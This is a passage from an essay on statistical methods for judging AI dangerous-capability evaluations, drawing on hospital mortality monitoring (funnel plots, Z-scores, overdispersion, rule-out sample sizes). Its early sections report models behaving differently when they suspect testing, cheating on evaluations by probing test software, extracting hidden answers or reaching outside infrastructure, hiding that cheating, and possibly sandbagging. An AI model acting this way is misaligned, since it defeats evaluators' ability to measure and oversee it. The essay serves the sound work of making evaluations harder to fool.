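A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers this among other obstacles to oversight. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't prove that the model believed it was being tested or that it changed its behaviour. But it leaves only 4% of runs to compare with the rest.

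Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Its investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test, and an AI judge rated whether this had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three other recent Anthropic models. He objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because a regulator can't adjust a result for an influence of unknown size.

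A model's own statements are a poor guide to whether it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank overview, cites AISI tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor.

Experiments that change what the model believes are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. This is a quick study of one artificial task, and peralice calls it very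 tentative. The effect is in the same direction as in earlier work by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn (2025) described that work in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*: removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

These results mostly concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Test awareness is less of a problem when measuring ability, because a model that performs as well as it can gives a usable score whether or not it recognises the test. The risk is that a dangerous model might deliberately underperform and so look harmless.

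### What raises a score without raising the danger

If test questions or their answers leak into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was doubted for this reason. Writing new questions is a remedy, but it takes experts' time, and the new questions can leak into training data too once anyone publishes them.

Models can also score well by cheating instead of doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model studied sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, unprompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test and probed the evaluation software for the answer. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure. More capable models did not cheat consistently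 more or less often than weaker ones, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction for cheating as models improve.

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far cheating can move a result. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. The tests are more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

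| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. That figure, 11.3 hours, would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes. Counting the cheating as success surely gives too high a figure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Much as with palliative patients, the result depends heavily on which cases count, and the disputed cases are not a random sample.

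### Saturation

The logistic curve used for patients' risk of death also shows, roughly, why a saturated test can't distinguish between models. Let a model's chance of solving a task be 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. If ability rises from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it, the success rate goes from 27% to 73%. If ability rises from four units above to six, the rate only goes from 98.2% to 99.8%, so the same gain in ability barely changes the score.

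A saturated test can still show that a model has at least a certain ability, but it can't rule out greater ability. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, but METR (2026) reported that the tasks could not provide one. It would have needed more hard tasks. In the autumn, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task about speeding up the training of a small language model and on information that Anthropic supplied. As tests saturate, an outside evaluator depends more on the developer, which weakens the reason for having one.

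Replacing a saturated test lets evaluators tell models apart again, but scores on the new test cannot be compared directly with the old threshold. To find the new test's equivalent of a 60% threshold on the retired one, the evaluator needs to run some of the same models on both.

### Why more trials do not help

All of these distortions are systematic errors, or biases. For an average of n independent trials, the expected squared error is

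bias² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of a single trial. More trials shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

Extra trials can make a wrong result look more certain. Suppose the alert threshold is a 50% success rate, and a model's true rate is exactly 50%, but weak elicitation cuts the measured rate to 40%. With 25 trials, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 10 points, so the score is one standard error below the threshold and a careful evaluator would hesitate to call the model safe. With 100 trials the gap is two standard errors, and with 400 it is four, so the evaluator becomes confident in the false conclusion that the model is below the threshold. Shallow coding can cause the opposite error at a large hospital, a false alarm that looks more convincing the more patients the hospital treats.

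Control limits, the lines beyond which a result counts as a signal, don't correct this bias, because analysts normally calculate them from the variation they expect around the standard. Wider limits would flag fewer hospitals with badly coded records, but they would also miss hospitals with real problems. Moving the limit to cancel the bias would work only if someone knew its size, which requires a different kind of evidence. An evaluator can change the suspected cause and measure how far the result moves, as peralice did with one line of text. Hospital staff can recode a sample of case notes, and AI testers can allow more attempts or write new questions.

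Each of these checks detects only the bias it was designed to detect. AISI reads the transcripts of all its published capability evaluations by hand, and to its knowledge no model has cheated in them without being caught. But it found that models often don't mention cheating in their written reasoning and don't reliably admit to it when asked. AISI would count any cheating its reviewers missed as an ordinary success.

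## Testing a single score against a limit

Once evaluators have dealt with bias as well as they can, they still have to ask whether chance alone could explain the gap between a score and its standard. The usual tool is the Z-score, which measures the gap in standard errors:

z = (y − t) / s₀

Here y is the observed result, t is the standard, and s₀ is the standard error the result would have if the true rate were exactly t. For a success rate over n trials, s₀ is √(t(1 − t)/n). Suppose the standard for a hacking evaluation is 10%, and a model succeeds in 32 of 200 trials, or 16%. Then s₀ is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 0.021, and the gap of 0.06 between the result and the standard is about 2.8 standard errors.

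If the model's true rate were exactly 10%, it would score more than 2 standard errors above the standard about 2.5% of the time, and more than 3 above it about 0.1% of the time. Scores that far below the standard are about as rare. (The round numbers 2 and 3 stand in for 1.96 and 3.09.) Hospital analysts commonly draw control limits at these two distances. In this example, the alert line is 2 standard errors above the standard, at 14.2%, and the alarm line is 3 above it, at 16.4%. A score of 16% is therefore an alert but not an alarm, though one more success would have crossed the alarm line.

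### Why the calculation assumes that the standard holds

The standard error should reflect the variation expected from a model exactly at the standard, because the test measures how surprising the score would be from such a model. In the example, calculating it from the observed rate instead would give √(0.16 × 0.84/200), or about 0.026, and a Z-score of only 2.3. The choice can change the conclusion. With 29 successes out of 200, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 9.6% to 19.4%, which includes the standard of 10%, yet the Z-score is 2.1, beyond the alert line. Spiegelhalter and colleagues regard the Z-score as the more appropriate comparison in such cases.

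Using the observed rate to calculate the standard error doesn't work when that rate is zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored zero out of 13, so its standard error would also be zero, as if 13 failures were enough to prove that the model could never succeed.

The formula also treats the standard as known exactly, which it often isn't. England once set each hospital trust a target for infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, based on the trust's count in a single year. The Taunton and Somerset trust had 37 cases in one year and only 23 in the next, which became its baseline. Over the following four years it had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases, and it missed its target in the first three, largely because its baseline year was lucky.

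An AI developer runs the same risk if it takes the standard from an older model's score. Suppose the 10% in the worked example came from 200 trials of the older model. Both scores would then contain chance error, the standard error of the difference would rise to about 0.034, and the Z-score would fall from 2.8 to 1.8, below the alert line.

### Exact limits for small counts

The 2.5% and 0.1% probabilities come from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is a poor approximation when few events are likely. Analysts usually model deaths with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. *The probability of being identified as an outlier* (Seaton and Manktelow, 2012) gives the example of a hospital with ten expected deaths. If its true risk is exactly as expected, it will have more than 16 deaths 2.7% of the time and more than 17 deaths 1.4% of the time, so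 no whole-number limit gives exactly 2.5%.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues handle this by placing the limit between whole numbers. They find the lowest count y for which the probability of y or fewer events exceeds the chosen level, p\*, and set the limit at

y − 0.5 + (p\* − P(fewer than y)) / P(exactly y)

For ten expected deaths and p\* = 0.975, y is 17, the probability of fewer than 17 deaths is about 0.973, and the probability of exactly 17 is about 0.013. The limit is therefore about 16.7, and 17 deaths would cross it. For p\* = 0.999, the limit is about 21.2. Using the bell curve instead would give a limit of 19.5, which a sound hospital crosses 0.35% of the time, more than three times as often as intended.

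In the worked example, the same method puts the alert line at 28.7 successes and the alarm line at 34.2, compared with 28.5 and 32.7 from the bell curve. A model with 32 successes would set off only an alert under both methods, but a model with 33 or 34 would set off an alarm under the bell curve and only an alert under the other method.

Other rounding rules are possible. Manktelow and Seaton (2012), in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits*, compared three: keep the false-alarm probability always below the nominal level, as close to it as possible, or always at or above it. The resulting limits differ by at most one death. But when they applied the rules to deaths among very premature babies in the East Midlands and Yorkshire, the first flagged no local health areas, the second flagged one and the third flagged three. They recommend choosing the rule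 before the analysis, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the rule that gives the result they want.

A more basic mistake is to use a confidence interval as a control limit. A confidence interval estimates the true rate from a result, whereas a control limit predicts results from an assumed true rate. Seaton and Manktelow calculated that when analysts build the limits from a common type of "exact" confidence interval, a sound hospital with up to 50 expected deaths typically crosses the upper limit about 1.2% of the time, not 2.5%. This means fewer false alarms, but also that more bad hospitals escape notice.

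### The funnel plot

A funnel plot shows many results at once, with each result on the vertical axis and its precision on the horizontal axis. For death rates, precision is usually the expected number of deaths, and for success rates it is the number of trials. The standard is a horizontal line, and the control limits are curves at t ± 2s₀ and t ± 3s₀. Because s₀ shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, the curves close in on the standard from left to right and form a funnel. For a standard of 10%, the upper limits are:

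| Trials | Alert line | Alarm line | Z-score of a 16% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.5% | 22.7% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 14.2% | 16.4% | 2.8 |
| 800 | 12.1% | 13.2% | 5.7 |
| 3,200 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 11.3 |

The same 16% score is unremarkable after 50 trials, but after 800 it is overwhelming evidence that the true rate is above the limit. A league table hides this effect of sample size. Even if every hospital were equally good, small hospitals would fill both the top and the bottom of the table, because their results vary most.

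The limits depend on the standard and the number of trials but not on the scores, so a regulator can draw them before any results arrive. An AI developer could also publish its limits before testing a model, which would partly answer the objection that outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied its threshold to Astra consistently.

Where the lines should go depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the mathematics doesn't require them to be at 2 and 3. For the MRSA targets, the English regulator marked a trust down if it was more than 1 standard error over its target and failed it at more than 3. The East Lancashire trust had targets of 50, 37 and 24 cases in successive years. It exceeded two of them, but by so little that the regulator still counted both as achieved. Spiegelhalter and colleagues acknowledge that such tolerance can look too lenient.

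### How often a real problem crosses the line

Control limits set how often a hospital with acceptable performance triggers a false alarm. The test's power is the probability that a bad hospital triggers an alarm. It depends on the limits, but also on how bad the hospital is and how many deaths analysts expect there.

With ten expected deaths, a hospital whose patients face double the normal risk will have 17 or more deaths 78% of the time. If the limit is one death higher, the figure is 70%. But a doubling of risk is extreme; at Shrewsbury and Telford, even the rise that prompted an investigation took the ratio only from 99 to 118. A hospital with a true excess of 20% would cross the upper 2.5% limit less than a third of the time if it had 50 expected deaths, and about half the time if it had 100. For an 80% chance of crossing each limit, the true risk has to be this many times the expected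 risk:

| Expected deaths | 2.5% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.73 | 3.40 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| 500 | 1.13 | 1.18 |

A small unit inside the funnel may therefore be anything from excellent to alarming. The figures also support the Imperial team's practice of holding back signals based on fewer than five expected deaths, though this means the team will rarely catch problems in rare procedures this way.

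Large hospitals have the opposite problem. The average trust in the official English indicator has about 2,400 deaths a year, so one standard error is about 2%. If the limits allowed only for chance, an excess of deaths of just over 6% would trigger an alarm. A difference that small could easily come from how staff code patients' illnesses, and even if it were real, it might not justify an investigation.

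AI evaluators can run into both problems with a single model, because they choose the number of trials. With 200 trials and a standard of 10%, a model whose true rate is 15% crosses the alert line about 61% of the time and the alarm line about 30%. With 20,000 trials, a score of 10.7% would cross the alarm line. That alarm would be correct if models became dangerous at 10%, but some of OpenAI's thresholds rest mostly on opinion, and nobody can claim that such a threshold is precise enough to separate 10% from 10.7%. An evaluator should decide in advance how large an excess would matter, then run enough trials to have a good chance of detecting it.

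### Reversing the burden of proof

All the tests so far start from the assumption that a model is no more capable than the standard, and look for evidence against it. A developer who has to show that a model is safe must instead assume that its success rate is at or above some limit, p₀, and look for evidence that the rate is lower. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) formalises this as a one-sided test. If a model has k successes in n independent trials, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate is below p₀ only if a model with a rate of exactly p₀ would get k or fewer successes at most 5% of the time. The paper uses exact probabilities rather than the bell curve, which is important because k is often zero.

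"Safe until shown dangerous" and "dangerous until shown safe" can lead to opposite decisions from the same data. Take a limit of 10% and 50 trials. A model with 4 successes, or 8%, is nowhere near the alert line, so a developer who presumes safety would release it. But a model with a true rate of 10% would do that badly or worse 43% of the time, so a developer who presumes danger would hold it back. The data fail both tests, and so would any result in the middle column here:

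| Trials | Shows a rate below 10% | Fails both tests | Crosses the alert line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–1 successes | 2–9 (4% to 18%) | 10 or more |
| 200 | 0–12 | 13–28 (6.5% to 14%) | 29 or more |
| 800 | 0–65 | 66–96 (8.3% to 12%) | 97 or more |

More trials shrink the middle column but never remove it. When a result falls in that column, the decision depends entirely on which presumption the developer started from. A report of "no significant evidence" of a dangerous capability after 50 trials tells readers very little unless the company also reports what the trials could have ruled out.

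The same arithmetic gives a reason not to reverse the burden of proof for small hospitals. Suppose a hospital with ten expected deaths had to prove, with 95% confidence, that its patients' risk was less than 20% above normal. It would pass only if it had six deaths or fewer. An average hospital would manage that only 13% of the time, so regulators would have to restrict most sound hospitals of this size.

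### What a record of failures can exclude

If a model's true success rate is p, the probability that it fails n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail 30 trials in a row 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), so 30 failures are weak evidence against a 5% success rate. To exclude a 1% rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. As a rule of thumb, n failures with no successes exclude rates above about 3/n at that confidence level. By the exact formula, Gemini 3 Pro's 13 failures exclude only rates above about 21%.

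*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites. Most of them measure how often a model produces harmful or unsafe answers rather than what it can do, but the statistics are the same. The suites have between 250 and 2,100 questions each. Seven are large enough to exclude a 1% rate if the model never fails, but none is large enough to exclude 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 trials. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on AdvBench, a suite of 520 prompts, 59% of the time.

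Kaur also shows that bounding one model's success rate takes far fewer trials than comparing two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models, an evaluator needs about 3,700 trials of each. When successes are rare, the Frontier Model Forum's least demanding approach, checking that a new model scores below an older one, therefore takes more trials than bounding the new model's rate.

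A test meant to show that a model's success rate is below a limit also needs enough power to clear models that are below it. Suppose the limit is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.5%. The model has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success, so a developer who requires zero successes will usually fail to clear it. A longer test that allows a few successes works better. For an 80% chance of clearing this model, the developer needs nearly 2,000 trials, with up to 12 successes allowed.

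Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculated such power curves and applied their tests to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported a capability as absent had too few trials to rule it out at the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capability anyway. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a way to stop testing early, which reduces the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent.

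### Which rate to exclude

A limit of 1% per attempt may be too loose if attackers can keep trying, since it allows a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% per attempt, and showing that the rate is no higher takes about 30,000 trials with no successes.

For tasks with several steps, the answer also depends on what the attacker loses when a step fails. Phuong and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents could carry out tasks relevant to spreading and sustaining themselves. They divided one task into four milestones and ran each agent ten times from the start of each milestone. Two early Gemini models each failed all 40 runs. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest number of attempts the agent could have in real use for which 40 failures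 would still show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone.

After forty failures, the success rate at every milestone could still be as high as about 8.8%, which would give the agent a chance of about 0.00006 of passing all four in a row. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. Such a run could start at any of 166 points in 169 attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most 166 × 0.00006, or just under 1%. A computer-assisted calculation shows that the chance stays below 1% up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it can finish with any four successes, and there are 210 ways to choose four attempts out of ten. The chance of finishing then exceeds 1% at the eleventh attempt.

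So the same 40 failures support either 185 attempts or 10. Software agents can usually save their work, so 10 is the safer figure for many tasks. Even the figure of 10 assumes that the agent has no other route to the goal, and that it does no better at each milestone in real use than it did when the testers placed it there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the failures don't test the second assumption.

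### What the trial count leaves out

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success in an evaluation sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A rule-out therefore holds only for the conditions of the test. Meta once concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, according to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. The essay accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't established that.

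Kaur's remedy is a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and measuring how often the procedure elicits it. Suppose a team of skilled testers succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and wrongly reports success with 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by that team divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. An evaluator using automated prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a single harmful answer to get equally strong evidence. A campaign of 100 linked attempts counts as one trial here, because each attempt builds on the last. A positive control can still mislead if the new model recognises the test and hides the capability, since the 90% would then come from a model that behaved differently.

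## Overdispersion: when scores vary more than chance predicts

The Z-scores in the worked example assume that scores differ from their standard only because of chance in the individual trials. Real results usually vary more than chance alone would produce, and statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. If analysts ignore it, their control limits are too narrow, and hospitals that are performing acceptably set off alarms. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* gives an example from a national audit of heart patients at 41 hospitals. With ordinary limits, several hospitals were outliers. The variance of the results was about 4.4 times what chance would produce, and once the limits allowed for this, only one hospital had a high enough rate for an alert.

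### Where the extra variation comes from

Spiegelhalter and colleagues list four causes, and each has a rough equivalent in AI evaluation.

- **Great precision.** With thousands of deaths or trials, even trivial differences stand out from chance.
- **Policy choices.** If one hospital gives every patient a certain check and another gives it to nobody, their rates differ because of a decision. An AI evaluator's choice of how many attempts to allow has a similar effect.
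- **Inadequate risk adjustment.** After the English family doctor Harold Shipman was found to have murdered more than 200 patients, a pilot study looked for other doctors with high death rates. It flagged many, who turned out to have innocent explanations such as looking after elderly people in care homes. For AI models, the equivalent is an uneven mix of easy and hard tasks.
- **Real differences in quality**, or, for AI models, in ability.

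Ideally, an analyst would find the cause and remove it. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that statistical correction should be a last resort, after a search for missing explanatory factors. Too many points outside the funnel are a sign that the analyst doesn't yet understand the data, and widening the funnel hides it. But a regulator with 160 hospitals and a deadline can't find every cause, so some correction is usually necessary.

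### How the correction works

Suppose a regulator has calculated these Z-scores for ten hospitals:

−2.6, −1.8, −1.1, −0.7, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 6.0

If chance were the only source of variation, the average squared Z-score would be about 1. Here it is 5.5, but the last hospital accounts for about two-thirds of the total. If 5.5 were used to widen the limits, that hospital's own excess would make it less likely to trigger an alarm.

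Winsorizing reduces this problem by pulling in the most extreme scores at each end before estimating the spread. Pulling in 10% at each end changes 6.0 to 2.1 and −2.6 to −1.8, the values of their neighbours. The average squared Z-score of the adjusted list is the multiplicative overdispersion factor, φ:

φ = (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_I²) / I

where I is the number of hospitals. In this example φ is 2.0. The regulator then divides each hospital's original Z-score by √φ. The last hospital's score falls from 6.0 to 4.2, which is still an alarm. Without Winsorizing it would have fallen to 2.6, only an alert.

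The multiplicative method assumes that every result is noisier than the formula for s₀ allows. An additive method assumes instead that each hospital has its own true rate, and that these rates are spread around the standard with variance τ². The adjusted Z-score is then

z = (y − t) / √(s₀² + τ²)

To estimate τ², analysts work out how far the squared Z-scores exceed what chance would produce, and convert the excess to the scale of the results:

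τ² = (Iφ − (I − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

where w is 1/s² for each hospital, s being the standard error of its result. If the answer is negative, they set τ² to zero.

In the worked example, a model scored 16% in 200 trials against a standard of 10%, which gave a Z-score of 2.8. If φ is 2, the Z-score falls to 2.0, exactly on the alert line. If instead τ is 0.03 (3 percentage points), the combined standard error is √(0.021² + 0.03²), or about 0.037, and the Z-score falls to 1.6, below the alert line.

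The control limits become t ± k·s₀√φ or t ± k√(s₀² + τ²), where k is 2 for an alert and 3 for an alarm. With φ = 2, the alert line rises from 14.2% to 16% and the alarm line from 16.4% to 19%. With τ = 0.03, they rise instead to 17.3% and 21%.

The two corrections differ most when there are many trials. These are the Z-scores of a 16% result:

| Trials | No correction | φ = 2 | τ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
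| 50 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 800 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 3,200 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

With the additive correction, the Z-score for a score of 16% approaches 2 as the number of trials grows but never passes it, because more trials don't reduce variation that affects all the trials together. The correction stops trivial differences from setting off alarms. For example, a score of 10.7% after 20,000 trials has a Z-score of 0.2 instead of 3.3. But a true rate of 16% may never cause an alert, however long the evaluator tests.

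Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive method because it usually fits hospital data better. The scatter of results often stops narrowing as hospitals get larger, as one would expect if hospitals really differ. Hospitals with high or low results also tend to stay that way over time. Of the eight trusts with fewer deaths than expected in NHS England's August 2026 figures, seven had also been low a year earlier.

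Some indicators need no correction for overdispersion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the ordinary funnel fitted deaths after a stroke very well. When scores vary far more than chance predicts, they suggest that it may be better to replace statistical limits with bands set by judgement.

### Emergency deaths in 2006

The choice between the two methods mattered for the Mid Staffordshire trust. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths among adult emergency admissions at 168 acute trusts in the third quarter of 2006. They drew the funnel with no correction, with a multiplicative correction and with an additive correction.

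The multiplicative correction doubled the standard error, so φ was about 4. The additive correction had a τ of 0.05, measured on the square root of observed deaths divided by expected deaths. (Taking the square root makes the scatter more symmetrical.) Those two values determine roughly how large an excess of deaths each funnel tolerates before the upper 99.8% limit, the alarm line:

| Expected deaths in the quarter | No correction | Multiplicative | Additive |
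|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 71% | 48% |
| 200 | 23% | 48% | 41% |
| 300 | 19% | 39% | 39% |
| 800 | 11% | 23% | 35% |

Mid Staffordshire was above the additive limit but below the multiplicative one. It must also have been outside the uncorrected limits, which are narrower than the additive ones at every size. The paper describes the trust as outside the limits "only" with the additive model, but this is true only when comparing the two corrections.

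A regulator using the multiplicative correction would therefore have seen no alarm on this chart for a trust where investigators later found serious failings. But a large trust with 800 expected deaths and a 30% excess would cross the multiplicative limit and not the additive one.

A single quarter's data can't easily show which correction is right. Michael Campbell and colleagues at the University of Sheffield, commenting on the paper, supported the additive method after looking at a full year of deaths. In their funnel plot, the points were spread almost as widely for large hospitals as for small ones. They also noted the drawback that smaller hospitals "can get away with" higher death rates because their limits are wider.

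### The two sets of limits in the official indicator

The Sheffield group was evaluating the new national mortality indicator, the SHMI, which had two sets of limits from its first year. The *Indicator Specification* (2015) from HSCIC, the body that then handled the NHS's data, defines both. The exact limits allow only for chance and are set at 99.8%, or about 3 standard errors. The additive limits allow for differences between trusts and are set at 95%, or about 2 standard deviations. Since January 2012, the published figures have labelled trusts as higher than expected based on the additive limits alone.

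In 2012, the statistics magazine Significance published plots comparing exact and additive limits on the same data. 34 trusts were above the exact limits, but only 10 were above the additive ones. According to the article, a system that flags more than a handful of trusts is unlikely to have much credibility in the NHS. The article also pointed out that using additive limits means implicitly accepting large differences in performance between trusts, even for similar patients, when the public might expect similar care everywhere.

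The additive limits are narrower than 95% limits should be, because HSCIC's method underestimates the spread. It drops the top and bottom 10% of trusts, instead of pulling them in to the cutoffs, and calculates τ² from the rest. The middle 80% of a bell curve has only 44% of the variance of the whole curve, so limits meant to be about 2 standard deviations from the average are closer to 1.3. About 10% of trusts, or 11 or 12 of the 118, would cross each limit even if every trust belonged to the same bell curve. The August 2026 figures had 11 high trusts and 8 low ones.

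This calculation assumes that NHS England still uses the 2015 method. If it does, the number of high trusts is a poor guide to how many have a problem, though the 11 trusts may still have problems. Campbell and colleagues reached a similar view by a different argument, writing that the additive limits essentially turn the exercise into a ranking. Winsorizing has a milder form of the same bias. Spiegelhalter and colleagues considered a factor to correct for it but generally left it out because it made the limits rather wide. Since May 2026, NHS England has published the control limits with the data, which makes them easier to check.

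### What varies in an AI evaluation

AI evaluations have many sources of extra variation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses differences between tasks, prompts, groups of similar questions, programs that turn a model into an agent, and repeated runs of the same test. The person or AI model that grades the answers can add more.

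The usual formula assumes that trials are independent, so scores can vary more than it predicts when a test contains groups of similar questions. Woody Caan, a former NHS manager, commented on Spiegelhalter and colleagues' paper that violent incidents in hospitals clustered on "nightmare" shifts, when one led to another. Failures on test tasks can also cluster, since a model that can't use a particular debugging tool will probably fail every task that needs it.

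Repeated attempts at the same task are the simplest case. Suppose the 200 trials in the worked example were five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and let ρ be the correlation between attempts at the same task. Then

φ = 1 + (5 − 1)ρ

A correlation of 0.25 is enough to give the φ of 2 used above. If the model either always passes or always fails each task, ρ is 1 and φ is 5. The 200 trials then contain no more information about the model's general ability than 40 would.

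Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. It is usually what matters for a dangerous capability, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the test.

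Keller and colleagues analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The textbook standard error (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions) gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who uses one formula for both will therefore misstate the uncertainty in one of them.

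The paper also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution. The variance of that distribution plays much the same role as τ² does for hospitals. These models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions.

They can also show whether an evaluator should add questions or repeat the existing ones. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a table question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Because of this difference, which the averages don't show, an evaluator would learn relatively little from repeating the table questions and more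 from adding new ones.

Matching two sets of questions by difficulty label does not reliably make them comparable. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the question writers' labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Two versions of a hacking test that experts consider equally hard could therefore give noticeably different scores.

### Small samples and borrowed information

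Luettgau and colleagues developed HiBayES for expensive evaluations, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run and there may be fewer than 20 results. It is a Bayesian method, so it combines the data with a prior, a stated assumption about which values are plausible. It also uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, and moves it further when the group has little data.

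One demonstration of HiBayES tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rate was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling the questions would give about 78%, because most were about reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance was midway between the two subjects, with a wide interval that covered both. This summary is less misleading, although for a dangerous capability the separate scores matter more than any overall figure.

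Another demonstration compared Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and the method gave similar differences to ordinary t-tests. On one coding benchmark, the intervals were 34% to 40% for one model and 47% to 53% for the other. With hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, borrowing information changed little.

The prior matters much more when samples are small. In the Claude example, the prior gave most weight to small differences between the two subjects. The actual gap was more than ten times the typical gap under that prior, on the method's log-odds scale. The example included enough questions, in the thousands, to outweigh the prior, which ten questions could not have done.

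Partial pooling could therefore hide a model with one dangerous skill. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at a hacking task, while its average on related tasks is 10%, and success rates typically differ between tasks by 10 percentage points. A simple form of pooling that weights each source by its precision would estimate the model's hacking success rate at about 25%. A test for outliers with the same allowance for spread would give a Z-score of 3.6, which would trigger an alarm. Spiegelhalter and colleagues preferred hypothesis tests for hospitals partly because shrinking each estimate towards the average can obscure the outliers that a regulator is looking for.

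HiBayES is more helpful for scores near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues note that with a 25% threshold, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. They recommend checking whether the whole interval lies above or below the threshold. Their rule for comparing two models is less safe, because it treats them as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A new model with 2 successes in 10 trials has an interval from roughly 5% to 50%, which would contain the whole interval of a well-tested older model at 10%. The two would count as equivalent under this rule, even though the new model might be several times more capable.

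### Estimating the allowance with few developers

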